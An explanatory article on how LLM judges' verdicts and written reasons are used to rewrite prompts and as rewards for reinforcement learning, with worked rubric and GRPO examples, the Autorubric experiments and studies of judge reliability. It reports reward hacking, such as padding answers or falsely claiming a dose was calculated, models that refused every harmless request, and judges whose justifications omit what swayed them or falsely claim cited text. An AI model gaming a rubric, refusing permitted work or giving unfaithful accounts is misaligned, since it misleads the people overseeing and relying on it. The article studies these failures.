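# Using natural-language feedback from LLM judges to improve prompts and train models

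## How a judge's verdicts and reasons become a learning signal

A large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output is called an LLM judge. Given a question, an answer and a list of criteria, it decides which criteria the answer meets and explains why in a sentence. Developers use these grades to compare finished systems and to improve the systems being graded. A second model can use the judge's reasons to rewrite the prompt that produced the answer, or a training algorithm can add up the judge's decisions into a reward. Some newer methods train the graded model on the reasons.

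When a system improves after a judge has graded it, it is hard to tell whether the written reasons helped or the scores alone caused the improvement. It is also hard to tell whether a higher grade means a better answer or only one that the judge prefers.

### Tasks without an answer key

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the code against tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that open-ended questions have no such check.

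A medical question from their dataset shows how searching for the correct number can misgrade answers. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 milliequivalents with the usual formula, but recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. A program that searched for "150" would pass an answer that guessed the number and explained nothing, and it would fail a sound answer that gave a sensible range. The method also can't grade essays, which have no such number to search for.

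Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that they often miss fluency, coherence and creativity. Human experts notice these qualities, but their grading is slow and expensive. Developers can train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Gunjal and colleagues argue that reward models need large numbers of human comparisons and tend to overfit to surface features such as length and formatting.

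An LLM judge with a rubric is a compromise between a program and an expert grader. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. It requires that a grader can check each criterion of a good rubric separately and that another grader would reach the same result. In the finest-grained rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question, so the grader decides only whether the answer does something, not how well. HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, uses this approach on a large scale, with 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations.

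### One answer and its grades

In a fictional case, a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a two-year-old with a temperature of 39 °C. A doctor has written four criteria for this question, three that add points and one that subtracts them. The judge reads the chatbot's answer and fills in the last two columns.

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names warning signs that call for urgent care | 3 | Met | The answer lists trouble breathing, a stiff neck and unusual drowsiness. |
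| Gives a medicine dose that fits the child's weight | 2 | Not met | The answer recommends paracetamol but gives no dose. |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Met | The answer explains the one medical term it uses. |
| Recommends aspirin, which is unsafe for young children | −2 | Not met | The only medicine in the answer is paracetamol. |

The judge's decision on a single criterion is a verdict, and the sentence beside it is a justification. The rubric score combines the verdicts into one number. Write *w* for the weight of a criterion, and let *v* be 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. Then:

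rubric score = (sum of *w* × *v* over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

In this example, the score is (3 + 0 + 1 − 0) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67. If the answer had also recommended aspirin, the penalty would have lowered the score to 2/6. An answer that did nothing but recommend aspirin would score below zero.

The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a British government version of the benchmark, describes the same arithmetic. This version calls the judge separately for each criterion, gets back a verdict with a short reason, and leaves negative points out of the divisor. Gunjal and colleagues instead phrase the pitfalls positively ("avoids misinformation") and divide by all the weights. Under their rule, avoiding aspirin earns 2 points, and the same answer scores 6/8, or 0.75. Neither score is more correct, so a rubric score means little without the rubric and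 the scoring rule.

Adding up the verdicts also loses information. An answer that met all three positive criteria but recommended aspirin would score (6 − 2)/6, which is again 0.67, even though it needs a dangerous sentence removed and the earlier answer needs a dose added. The four verdicts can combine in 16 ways but produce only nine different scores. The justifications also contain details missing from the verdicts, such as which medicine the answer named.

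### Giving the reasons to a model that rewrites the prompt

Prompt optimisation searches for better instructions without changing the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training). Suppose the chatbot's first prompt only tells it to be a helpful medical assistant. The optimiser runs this prompt on a batch of questions and passes the answers, verdicts and justifications to a second model, or to the same model in a separate call. That model diagnoses the failures and proposes a new prompt, a step called reflection. If a justification reads "recommends paracetamol but gives no dose", the model might add an instruction to ask for a child's weight, or to state the dose per kilogram, whenever the chatbot suggests a medicine. The optimiser then grades answers from the new prompt with the same rubrics and keeps the prompt if the average score has risen, and the cycle starts again.

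Some papers call the written criticism a textual gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient is a set of numbers giving the direction in which to change each weight. The criticism similarly indicates how to change the prompt, but the term is only an analogy, because the reflecting model doesn't compute a derivative to get from "gives no dose" to the sentence it adds.

That connection can go wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish a judge's explanation of a grade from feedback, which they define as actionable suggestions for improvement. A justification is an explanation, so the reflecting model has to turn it into advice that applies to other questions. The model might instead write the dose for this particular two-year-old into the prompt, which would correct this answer but mislead the next parent who asks about a different child.

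Prompt optimisation uses the judge's scores as well as its reasons, because prompts are selected by score. So a better final prompt does not prove that the reasons helped. A model that reworded the prompt without seeing the reasons would probably also find improvements, given enough tries and a score to select by. To show that the reasons helped, an experiment has to include a comparison with something like that search.

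### Turning the scores into a reward

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the model being trained, which researchers call the policy. Much of the work with rubrics uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected score on each question. GRPO instead has the policy answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

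Suppose the policy writes four answers to the parent, and the judge's verdicts give them rubric scores of 0.67, 0.33, 1.00 and 0.00. Subtracting the mean, 0.50, from each score gives that answer's advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as how much better an action is than the average. The original form of GRPO also divides this difference by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.37 here.

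| Answer | Rubric score | Score minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the graded answer above) | 0.67 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| B | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.45 |
| C | 1.00 | +0.50 | +1.34 |
| D | 0.00 | −0.50 | −1.34 |

The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the policy is more likely to write answers like A and C and less likely to write answers like B and D. To keep the steps small, it caps how much any one update can gain from shifting the probabilities and penalizes the policy for diverging from a reference copy of the model.

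When GRPO uses one score for each whole answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer gets the same advantage. In answer A, the sentence that recommends paracetamol without a dose therefore gets as much credit as the useful list of warning signs. The judge pinpointed this fault in its justification, but the algorithm never receives the justification.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues against dividing, because this gives extra weight to questions on which the answers' scores barely differ. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, uses the plain differences in the third column and also removes a correction for answer length. The choice matters when a fallible judge supplies the scores, because the division can magnify the judge's mistakes. Suppose all four answers name the warning signs and omit the dose,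 and the judge faults just one of them for jargon. The scores are then 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.50. With the division, the answer faulted for jargon gets an advantage of −1.73, a heavier penalty than answer D received above for scoring zero. Without the division, its advantage is −0.125.

If all the answers in a group get the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the scores give no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026) analyse such groups in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*; DAPO, another variant, discards them. With a rubric, however, answers can get the same score for different reasons. Two answers that omit the dose and two complete answers that recommend aspirin all score 0.67, so every advantage is zero, even though the judge has written two different and useful complaints.

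Ordinary rubric-based reinforcement learning discards the judge's justification and keeps only the number. The reward formula of Gunjal and colleagues uses only weights and yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge wrote a page on each criterion but gave the same verdicts, the policy would receive the same update. In practice, these algorithms need a number, and as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes, free-text critiques are expressive but difficult to turn into one.

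### Training the weights on the reasons

The developer can also put the justification in the model's context, the text the model reads as it writes. The chatbot gets the parent's question, its first answer and the remark about the missing dose, then writes a second answer, which may include a dose. The developer then trains the model to give the improved answer from the question alone. A related method, self-distillation, trains the model to make the same word-by-word predictions without the feedback as it made with it.

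Training on the revised answer gives a more specific signal than GRPO, since the revision differs from the first answer mainly where the judge found fault. Unlike prompt optimisation, it adds nothing to the prompt when the model is used. But it depends more on the justification being right and on the model being able to act on it. If the judge overlooked a dose that the answer included, GRPO would score the answer a little too low, whereas here the model might try to fix a problem that doesn't exist and spoil a good answer.

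### Precedents from 2022 to 2024

The written feedback first used to train models came from people. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues commented on 100 machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. A model with 175 billion parameters used each comment to write 20 revisions of the summary, and the team trained GPT-3 on the revisions that a similarity measure rated closest to the comments. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for summaries from a model trained on the unrevised summaries. With an error of about 5 points on each figure, that gap is at most suggestive. A side experiment tested the effect of the comments more directly. Revisions included points from the comment 72% of the time when the model was given the comment, and 15% of the time when it was not.

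Larger models were much better at using comments. On an artificial task, deleting named offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.7% of the time. A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), reports the same pattern. These results describe the models of those years, but learning from comments still requires a model that can use them.

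Later in 2022, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human critic with a model in *Constitutional AI*. The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer using a written principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and revised it. It went through four rounds of criticism and revision per request, and the team trained a model on the revisions. In a second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers. The team used these choices to train a preference model, whose numerical score served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

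Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critiques helped by asking models to revise their answers without writing one first. Small models did worse without the critique, while for large models it made no noticeable difference. The team found many of their 52-billion-parameter model's critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. They kept the critiques mostly for transparency. This was evidence, as early as 2022, that a model can improve an answer after reading criticism even when the criticism isn't the cause. However, larger models picked the better of two answers more accurately when they first wrote out their reasoning, so reasons can make a verdict more reliable even if training later discards them.

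OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards went furthest in using only numbers from the judge. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke a safety policy into small propositions, such as "the refusal contains a short apology" or "the refusal criticises the user". They had observed that models classify such narrow points more accurately than they rate an answer against a whole policy. Their judge could output only "yes" or "no", so it gave no reasons. The team took the judge's probability of "yes" for each proposition, fitted weights so that the weighted sum ranked sample answers correctly, and added that sum to the usual reward during training.

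On a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and not refusing harmless requests, the rule-based model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels. The difference came from refusals. In the human evaluation, the model trained on human labels never produced unsafe content, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The rule-based model refused about 3%, and about 3% of its answers were unsafe. A model with no safety training scored 95.8, only 1.3 points below the rule-based model.

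### Why a judge's score is only a proxy

All these methods use training or search to raise a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality people actually want, which here is good advice for the parent. A rubric score can differ from that quality for two reasons. The rubric lists only what its writer thought of, and the judge can be wrong about whether an answer meets it. Li and colleagues describe how the wording of the judge's prompt can sway its grades, and how a judge that scores one answer above another may reverse the order when it compares the two side by side.

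Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without serving the intended goal, or while damaging it. For example, an answer to the parent could list forty warning signs, which would meet the three-point criterion but bury the few signs that matter. It could also assure the parent that a dose suits the child's weight without having calculated one, and a careless judge might accept the claim. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Shan and Shao therefore treat reward hacking as a kind of overfitting, in which the policy adapts too closely to one brittle version of the rubric.

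Early systems already had this problem. When Bai and colleagues trained for too long, their model became overly harsh or began adding stock reassurance to its replies, telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts. Training on human labels did not prevent the problem either. Mu and colleagues' first training run on human safety data produced a model that got a "perfect" safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The comparison data had too few examples that marked such refusals as bad.

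Prompt optimisation carries the same risk, since it also keeps whatever raises the score. But any trick it finds is written in the prompt, where a person can read it, rather than in the model's weights, as with reinforcement learning.

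## One rubric judge used both ways: the Autorubric experiments

Autorubric is an open-source program that grades text with LLM judges. In their paper *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used its grades in both of the ways described above. In one experiment, they passed the judge's criticisms to a model that rewrote a prompt, and in another, they used the rubric score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Scores rose in both experiments. Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how well their judges agreed with each other and with existing labels, which helps in interpreting the gains.

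### How the program grades

Autorubric calls the judge once per criterion, so grading an answer on ten criteria with a panel of three judges takes thirty calls. In each call, the judge must give a verdict and justify it in one or two sentences that cite the answer's text. Separate calls should reduce halo effects, in which a good impression on one criterion lifts the marks on others. Psychologists documented these effects in human raters long ago. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also gives halo effects as the reason for grading criteria one at a time.

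The judge may also abstain if it can't tell whether the answer meets a criterion, for example because an attachment is missing. By default, the program then leaves that criterion out of the score. Judges don't always use this option well. On a chatbot benchmark that Rao and Callison-Burch built, one judge marked a criterion "not applicable" 16 times. The reference labels contained nine such cases, only six of which the judge also marked. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports the opposite fault in fact-checking. Its judges called claims true or false when the evidence was mixed, although their instructions let them answer that the evidence conflicted.

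With several judges, the program combines their votes, usually by majority. It then computes the rubric score with the formula in the previous section, except that a negative total counts as zero.

### Rewriting a reviewer's instructions

The prompt experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to review ten scientific papers. The rubric had ten yes-or-no criteria on the quality, style and efficiency of a review, including a penalty for misrepresenting the paper. Without instructions, the reviews scored 0.17 on average.

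The improvement loop started from one vague line of instructions. Gemini 3 Flash graded the resulting reviews, and the program collected the failed criteria, their pass rates and the judge's justifications. Gemini then used this feedback to write new instructions. In one run the reviews failed seven of the ten criteria, and the new instructions had sections for each problem. The loop resembles GEPA, a method for evolving prompts from written feedback, but stopped after one revision.

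| Instructions for the reviewer | Score from Gemini 3 Flash (95% interval) | Score from GPT-5.4-mini (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One vague line | 0.47 (0.44–0.51) | 0.58 (0.52–0.63) |
| Expert's version | 0.82 (0.79–0.85) | 0.78 (0.74–0.83) |
| Vague line revised by Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) | 0.74 (0.69–0.78) |
| Vague line revised by GPT-5.4 | 0.86 (0.82–0.90) | not tested |

The revised instructions beat the vague line by a wide margin under both judges. It is unclear whether they beat the expert's version, because the intervals overlap and the second judge scored the expert's version higher. The intervals are probably too narrow, since they were computed as if every score were independent, although the same ten papers recur in each run. The columns also differ in the reviews being graded, because GPT-5.4-mini graded newly written ones.

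The cause of the improvement is harder to identify. Gemini learned from the failed criteria what the rubric rewards, which the vague line did not specify. A developer could have given it the same information by pasting all ten criteria into its prompt, without grading any reviews. The experiment did not test this, nor did it test giving Gemini the failed criteria without the justifications. It therefore shows that feedback from a rubric can produce much better instructions, but not that the judge's reasons contributed to the improvement. The feedback and the final scores also came from the same ten papers, so the instructions might work less well on others.

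A developer who looked only at the average score of 0.85 would miss two problems in the results for individual criteria. The share of reviews that passed the conciseness criterion fell from 100% to 50% after the revision, while the expert's instructions kept it at 100%. Llama also still made up details in 40 to 60% of its reviews, even though the new instructions told it to check the source. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the longer, more structured format gave it more room to invent things. The judge had a criterion for this fault and the instructions addressed it, so the limit was probably the small model rather than the feedback.

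### Training on the scores alone

The reinforcement learning experiment discarded the justifications. It used 402 prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complicated instructions in which each prompt has its own expert-curated criteria, averaging about seven. The model being trained, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, wrote answers in groups of eight, and the rubric score from Gemini 3 Flash was the reward. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps, or five passes through 321 of the prompts.

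The remaining 81 prompts served as a validation set, on which Gemini graded the policy every five steps. The average validation score rose from 0.756 before training to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. Scores on the training prompts also fell in the last two passes, so the late decline was not a case of the policy exploiting the judge's errors to gain reward, a failure that a later section covers.

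Rao and Callison-Burch report the gain at step 25. By then the policy met every criterion on 30 of the 81 prompts, up from 21, and its answers were a third shorter. The gain has a p-value of 0.032, meaning that a difference this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time if training had no effect.

That interpretation assumes that the researchers had settled on step 25 in advance. In fact they chose this checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) because it had the highest score on the 81 prompts, and then measured the gain on the same prompts. Nine checkpoints had a chance to beat the starting model, and the best of nine noisy scores is usually partly lucky. A simple correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons:

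0.032 × 9 ≈ 0.29

This correction is too strict here because the nine checkpoints are far from independent tries. Neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, and all nine are compared with the same starting score. The right p-value lies between 0.03 and 0.29. Choosing the best checkpoint also tends to exaggerate the gain, which was 0.039. The experiment lacked a third set of prompts, unused in choosing the checkpoint, that would have solved both problems. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge this and call the p-value descriptive. Every checkpoint from step 15 to step 35 scored above the starting model, which is some evidence of a real effect.

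A check with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge was inconclusive. On new answers from the original model and the step-25 checkpoint, the gain was only 0.023 (p = 0.243). Scores improved on 25 prompts, fell on 18 and stayed the same on 38. The number of answers that met every criterion rose from 25 to 26, compared with 21 to 30 when Gemini was the judge. Part of the original gain may have been specific to how Gemini grades, but the use of new answers could also explain the difference between the two judges' results. On IFEval, a separate benchmark whose instructions a program can check, the policy improved slightly, but that change could also be due to chance (p = 0.28).

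### How far the verdicts can be trusted

Both experiments depend on the judge's verdicts. On ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded reports from three research systems against 931 criteria. They gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. That sounds high, but two judges handing out passes at random, at the same rates as these two, would have agreed about 54% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

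kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.785 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.53, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini judged the criterion met and Claude judged it unmet.

The two judges ranked the research systems in the same order when scores were averaged over all the questions, but they agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions. This disagreement is worrying for reinforcement learning because GRPO compares answers to the same question, so errors that cancel out in a benchmark average still push the policy in the wrong direction on each question.

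The chatbot benchmark, CHARM-100, has 100 conversations, each with six reference labels for qualities such as factual accuracy, helpfulness and length. On 80 of them, the judges' average kappa against these labels was 0.68 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.46 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of judge made far more difference than the program's safeguards, such as shuffling the order of options or showing the judge graded examples. A panel of all three judges reached 0.63, below Gemini alone, because two weak judges can outvote a good one. The labels are imperfect, though. A language model wrote both the conversations and the labels, and a second round of annotation on half of them agreed with the first at a kappa of only 0.69.

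Gemini's errors on this benchmark were also lopsided. It caught 14 of the 20 answers labeled "too brief" (a recall of 0.70) but only 2 of the 14 that were too verbose (0.14). It rated 11 of the verbose answers "just right". A policy trained on such verdicts would lose reward for saying too little but hardly ever for padding. Gemini also passed 11 of the 28 answers that contained factual errors.

A third benchmark, RiceChem, consists of university chemistry exams with human marks. Gemini matched the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples per criterion. In a separate run, its lowest agreement with them was 15.6%, on a criterion that gave credit for a partial explanation. It repeatedly awarded credit that the human graders had withheld.

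Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. For *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote answers meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose, and a second model checked whether they did. After the team edited the rubrics to close such loopholes, the share of attempts that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges, measured on a scale similar to kappa, barely changed (0.531 to 0.519), so agreement alone would not have shown which version of the rubrics was easier to exploit.

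A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to difficult questions. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written from the question alone. When the model saw sample answers before writing the rubrics, accuracy was 66.8%.

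### Whether the reasons explain the verdicts

A correct verdict can come with a false justification. *Judging the Justification* (2026) includes an example in which one answer correctly gives a travel time of about 6.6 hours and the other gives five minutes because of a unit conversion error. Two judgments prefer the first answer, but only one identifies the error. The other accepts "about 5 minutes" as correct and bases its preference largely on presentation. Both judgments would produce the same reward in reinforcement learning. In prompt optimisation, the second would lead the reflecting model to try to improve presentation instead of arithmetic.

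More capable judges make such mistakes too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges notice when an answer cites an outdated technical standard. In a pilot, Gemini saw only the citation and flagged all 24 faulty answers, but gave the right reason for just 11. When it was given the text of both the old and the new standard, it almost always gave the right reason for the faults it caught. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes GPT-5 approving legal citations with the wrong page number. GPT-5 wrote that the cited page contained the supporting words, in one case "this exact language", when it did not. Autorubric requires judges to cite text, which makes such false claims easier to check, but someone still has to check them.

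A justification can also be accurate without being the reason for the judge's verdict. Researchers test for this by changing an irrelevant detail and checking whether the verdict changes and whether the justification mentions the detail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six judges pairs of answers with made-up labels about their origin, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than when the labels were swapped. None of its justifications mentioned the dates. On short stories, the same swap shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and its justifications didn't mention the dates either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found this pattern with fewer judges.

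A judge might reasonably consider a date when assessing a factual answer, though hardly when assessing a story. Even then, an honest justification would mention it. Other justifications named factors that had little effect. Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its justifications on factual questions, yet swapping those labels moved its choices by only 3 points. So the factors a judge names are a poor guide to the factors that affect its choices, at least for these models, several of which date from 2024.

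Autorubric's current default prompt asks for the verdict before the justification. A language model writes from left to right, so the justification cannot have shaped the verdict, although any hidden reasoning beforehand may have. Rao and Callison-Burch themselves describe LLM explanations as rationalisations after the fact. Asking for the explanation first usually makes judges more consistent, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). On that paper's harder questions, however, a few of the strongest models did as well or slightly better without an explanation.

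A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict may not base the verdict on that explanation. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small open models as judges on pairs of summaries, mostly two paraphrases of the same content. The judges first saw false labels for the kind of system that had written each summary, and then the true ones. When they gave their verdict straight away, they changed it in 76 to 85% of cases after seeing the true labels. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency first hardly helped.

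A stricter procedure lowered the rate to 5 to 22%. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts but no verdict. It then had to score the summaries from these notes alone, without editing them. Some of the improvement may come from ties, which became much more common under this procedure and were often the right verdict for two paraphrases. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and larger judges may behave differently.

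An unfaithful justification can still help someone rewrite a prompt. If the chatbot's answer to the parent really lacks a dose, "gives no dose" is good advice whatever made the judge fail it. But if the judge's verdicts depend on something missing from its justifications, such as a confident tone, the score may not change when the reflecting model fixes the stated fault. Selection by score can still push the prompt towards a confident tone, and the developer couldn't tell this from the written feedback.

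### Judges that favour their own answers

Judges also tend to be lenient towards text that they wrote themselves. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether narrow yes-or-no criteria limit this leniency. They used criteria that a program could check, so they knew the right verdicts, and compared how often a judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models.

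The largest gap was on a programming benchmark, where each criterion was whether the code would pass a particular test. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly. But when its own code failed a test, it was 20 times as likely to predict a pass as when an unrelated model's code failed. A strong programmer's mistakes may be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues repeated the comparison among answers of similar difficulty. The ratio shrank but remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Other judges showed much smaller effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8, and Qwen3-235B's was not clearly different from 1.

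On HealthBench, where the criteria call for more judgement, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after a correction for its general leniency. Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The two Llama models were, if anything, harder on their own answers. The panel's scores are only a proxy for the correct scores. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, and penalty criteria produced more than positive ones.

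Llama and Qwen wrote the answers in the Autorubric experiments, so no judge graded its own. But Gemini graded reviews that followed instructions it had written, and may have been biased towards its own criteria for a good review. Reviews that followed GPT-5.4's instructions scored just as well with Gemini, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out the bias, because each reviser worked from different reviews and feedback.

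The risk is greater when a model serves as both policy and judge, because training can then reinforce the mistakes the judge overlooks. Pombal and colleagues expect this to speed up reward hacking, though they did not test it. On IFEval, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Grading one criterion per call, which Autorubric does to prevent halo effects, produced slightly more self-preference than grading all criteria at once.

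## Does it matter what the feedback says? A test of textual gradients

Rao and Callison-Burch's improvement loop produced better instructions, but their experiment couldn't show whether the judge's reasons had helped. One way to find out is to give an optimiser a false answer key and see whether its prompts get worse. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on methods that treat written criticism as a gradient, and the prompts did not get significantly worse.

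### Criticism in place of a gradient

The term comes from Pryzant, Iter and colleagues at Microsoft (2023). *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* describes ProTeGi, their method for improving prompts that classify text, for example as hate speech or not. ProTeGi runs the prompt on 64 training examples and collects the errors. It shows a language model four errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them. It then asks the model to rewrite the prompt to fix each stated problem, and to paraphrase the results. It scores a sample of these candidates, keeps the best four and repeats the process with them.

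A numerical gradient points in the direction that increases a model's error, so training adjusts the model in the other direction. Pryzant and colleagues saw a parallel in written criticism of a prompt. The criticism describes what is wrong with the prompt, and the edit then changes the prompt in the "opposite semantic direction".

ProTeGi scored 3.9% higher on average over four tasks than a search that produced as many candidates but only paraphrased the prompt, without using any errors. The gain was modest, and there were early signs that the criticism wasn't always responsible for it. Test scores peaked after about three rounds, and some rewrites didn't address the criticism. In one hate-speech example, the criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The new prompt didn't mention indirect language and instead spelled out a definition of hate speech that the model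 had already learned.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, extended the analogy to systems that chain several model calls together. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Optimizing generative AI by backpropagating language model feedback* (2025). TextGrad first criticises the answer and then turns that into criticism of the prompt, which corresponds to the chain rule in calculus. Write *L* for the loss (the measure of error), *ŷ* for the model's output, θ for the weights and α for the step size. The chain rule gives the effect of the weights on the error by way of the output:

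∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂*ŷ* × ∂*ŷ*/∂θ

| Step | Training a network | Rewriting a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error | Compute *L* from the output and the right answer | Write an evaluation, for example by setting the model's answer beside the right one |
| Criticise the output | Compute ∂*L*/∂*ŷ* | Ask a model how the answer should change |
| Trace the fault back | Use the chain rule to get ∂*L*/∂θ | Show a model the prompt, the answer and the criticism, and ask how the prompt should change |
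| Update | Replace θ with θ − α × ∂*L*/∂θ | Ask a model to rewrite the prompt using that advice |

For the parent with the feverish two-year-old, the criticism of the answer might be that it should give a dose, and the criticism of the prompt might be that it doesn't include an instruction to give doses.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor and defend it as useful. They wanted one set of tools for systems built from language models, like the one automatic differentiation gave people for training almost any neural network. The analogy also suggested techniques to borrow. TextGrad joins the criticisms from several questions into one text, just as neural network training adds up the gradients from a batch. It can show the optimiser earlier versions of a prompt, imitating momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. But TextGrad has no equivalent of the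 learning rate α, because the language model decides how much to change.

With GPT-4o writing the feedback, TextGrad raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on school mathematics. DSPy, which searched at random for worked examples to put in the prompt, matched TextGrad on mathematics but reached only 84.9% on counting. TextGrad's mathematics prompt told the model to restate the problem, break it into small steps and check the calculations, which is general advice a mathematics teacher could have given without seeing the errors. TextGrad also tested each new prompt on validation questions before accepting it, so some of the improvement came from selecting prompts by score.

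### Training on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues treated the gradient metaphor as a hypothesis that written feedback behaves like a gradient and that the chain rule applies to it. If so, optimizing a prompt against a wrong answer key should ruin the prompt, just as training a network on wrong answers would ruin the network.

The experiments used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for everything and started from one-line prompts. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 expert-level science questions. Web of Lies describes people who accuse or vouch for each other, and the model has to work out which of three people tell the truth, though the right answer for a person is sometimes "unknown". Multistep Arithmetic uses invented mathematical operators.

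Each run went once through 30 training questions, three at a time, and so rewrote the prompt up to ten times. The team ran each method 30 times without validation, with every new prompt replacing the old one, and another five times with validation. In the runs with validation, the optimiser wrote three candidate prompts at each step, tested them on 50 other questions, and kept the best only if it beat the current prompt.

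To make the wrong keys, the team moved each GPQA answer to the next option, gave the Web of Lies puzzles random answers, and added a random number between −10 and 10 to the arithmetic results. They compared right and wrong keys 12 times, across the three tasks, with and without validation, and with two ways of writing the new prompt. None showed a significant loss from using the wrong keys. The smallest p-value was 0.20, far above the threshold of 0.0125 the team had set to allow for multiple tests.

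Leaving the answers out altogether hurt performance on Web of Lies in the runs without validation (p < 0.0001 for the three-step method). It had no significant effect on the other two tasks. On Web of Lies, missing answers did more harm than wrong ones, probably because even a random answer shows the optimiser that "unknown" for all three people is rarely right.

The chain of criticisms also made little difference. The team replaced the three requests with a single one that included the evaluation and asked Claude for a new prompt. The three-step method did better only on Web of Lies without validation (p = 0.0037). The single request may have been better on Multistep Arithmetic, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.030, with a threshold of 0.025).

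Feedback still had some value. Accuracy did not improve when Claude rephrased the prompt without seeing any questions, but it rose on GPQA Diamond and Multistep Arithmetic when the team asked Claude to improve the prompt, again without any data. Three-step feedback beat this blind improvement on Multistep Arithmetic, with and without validation, and on Web of Lies without validation. The paper's appendix also lists a p-value of 0.0045 for this comparison on GPQA Diamond without validation, which the main text doesn't mention. Seeing questions and its own attempts at them therefore helped Claude, but it is much less clear that knowing which attempts were right helped.

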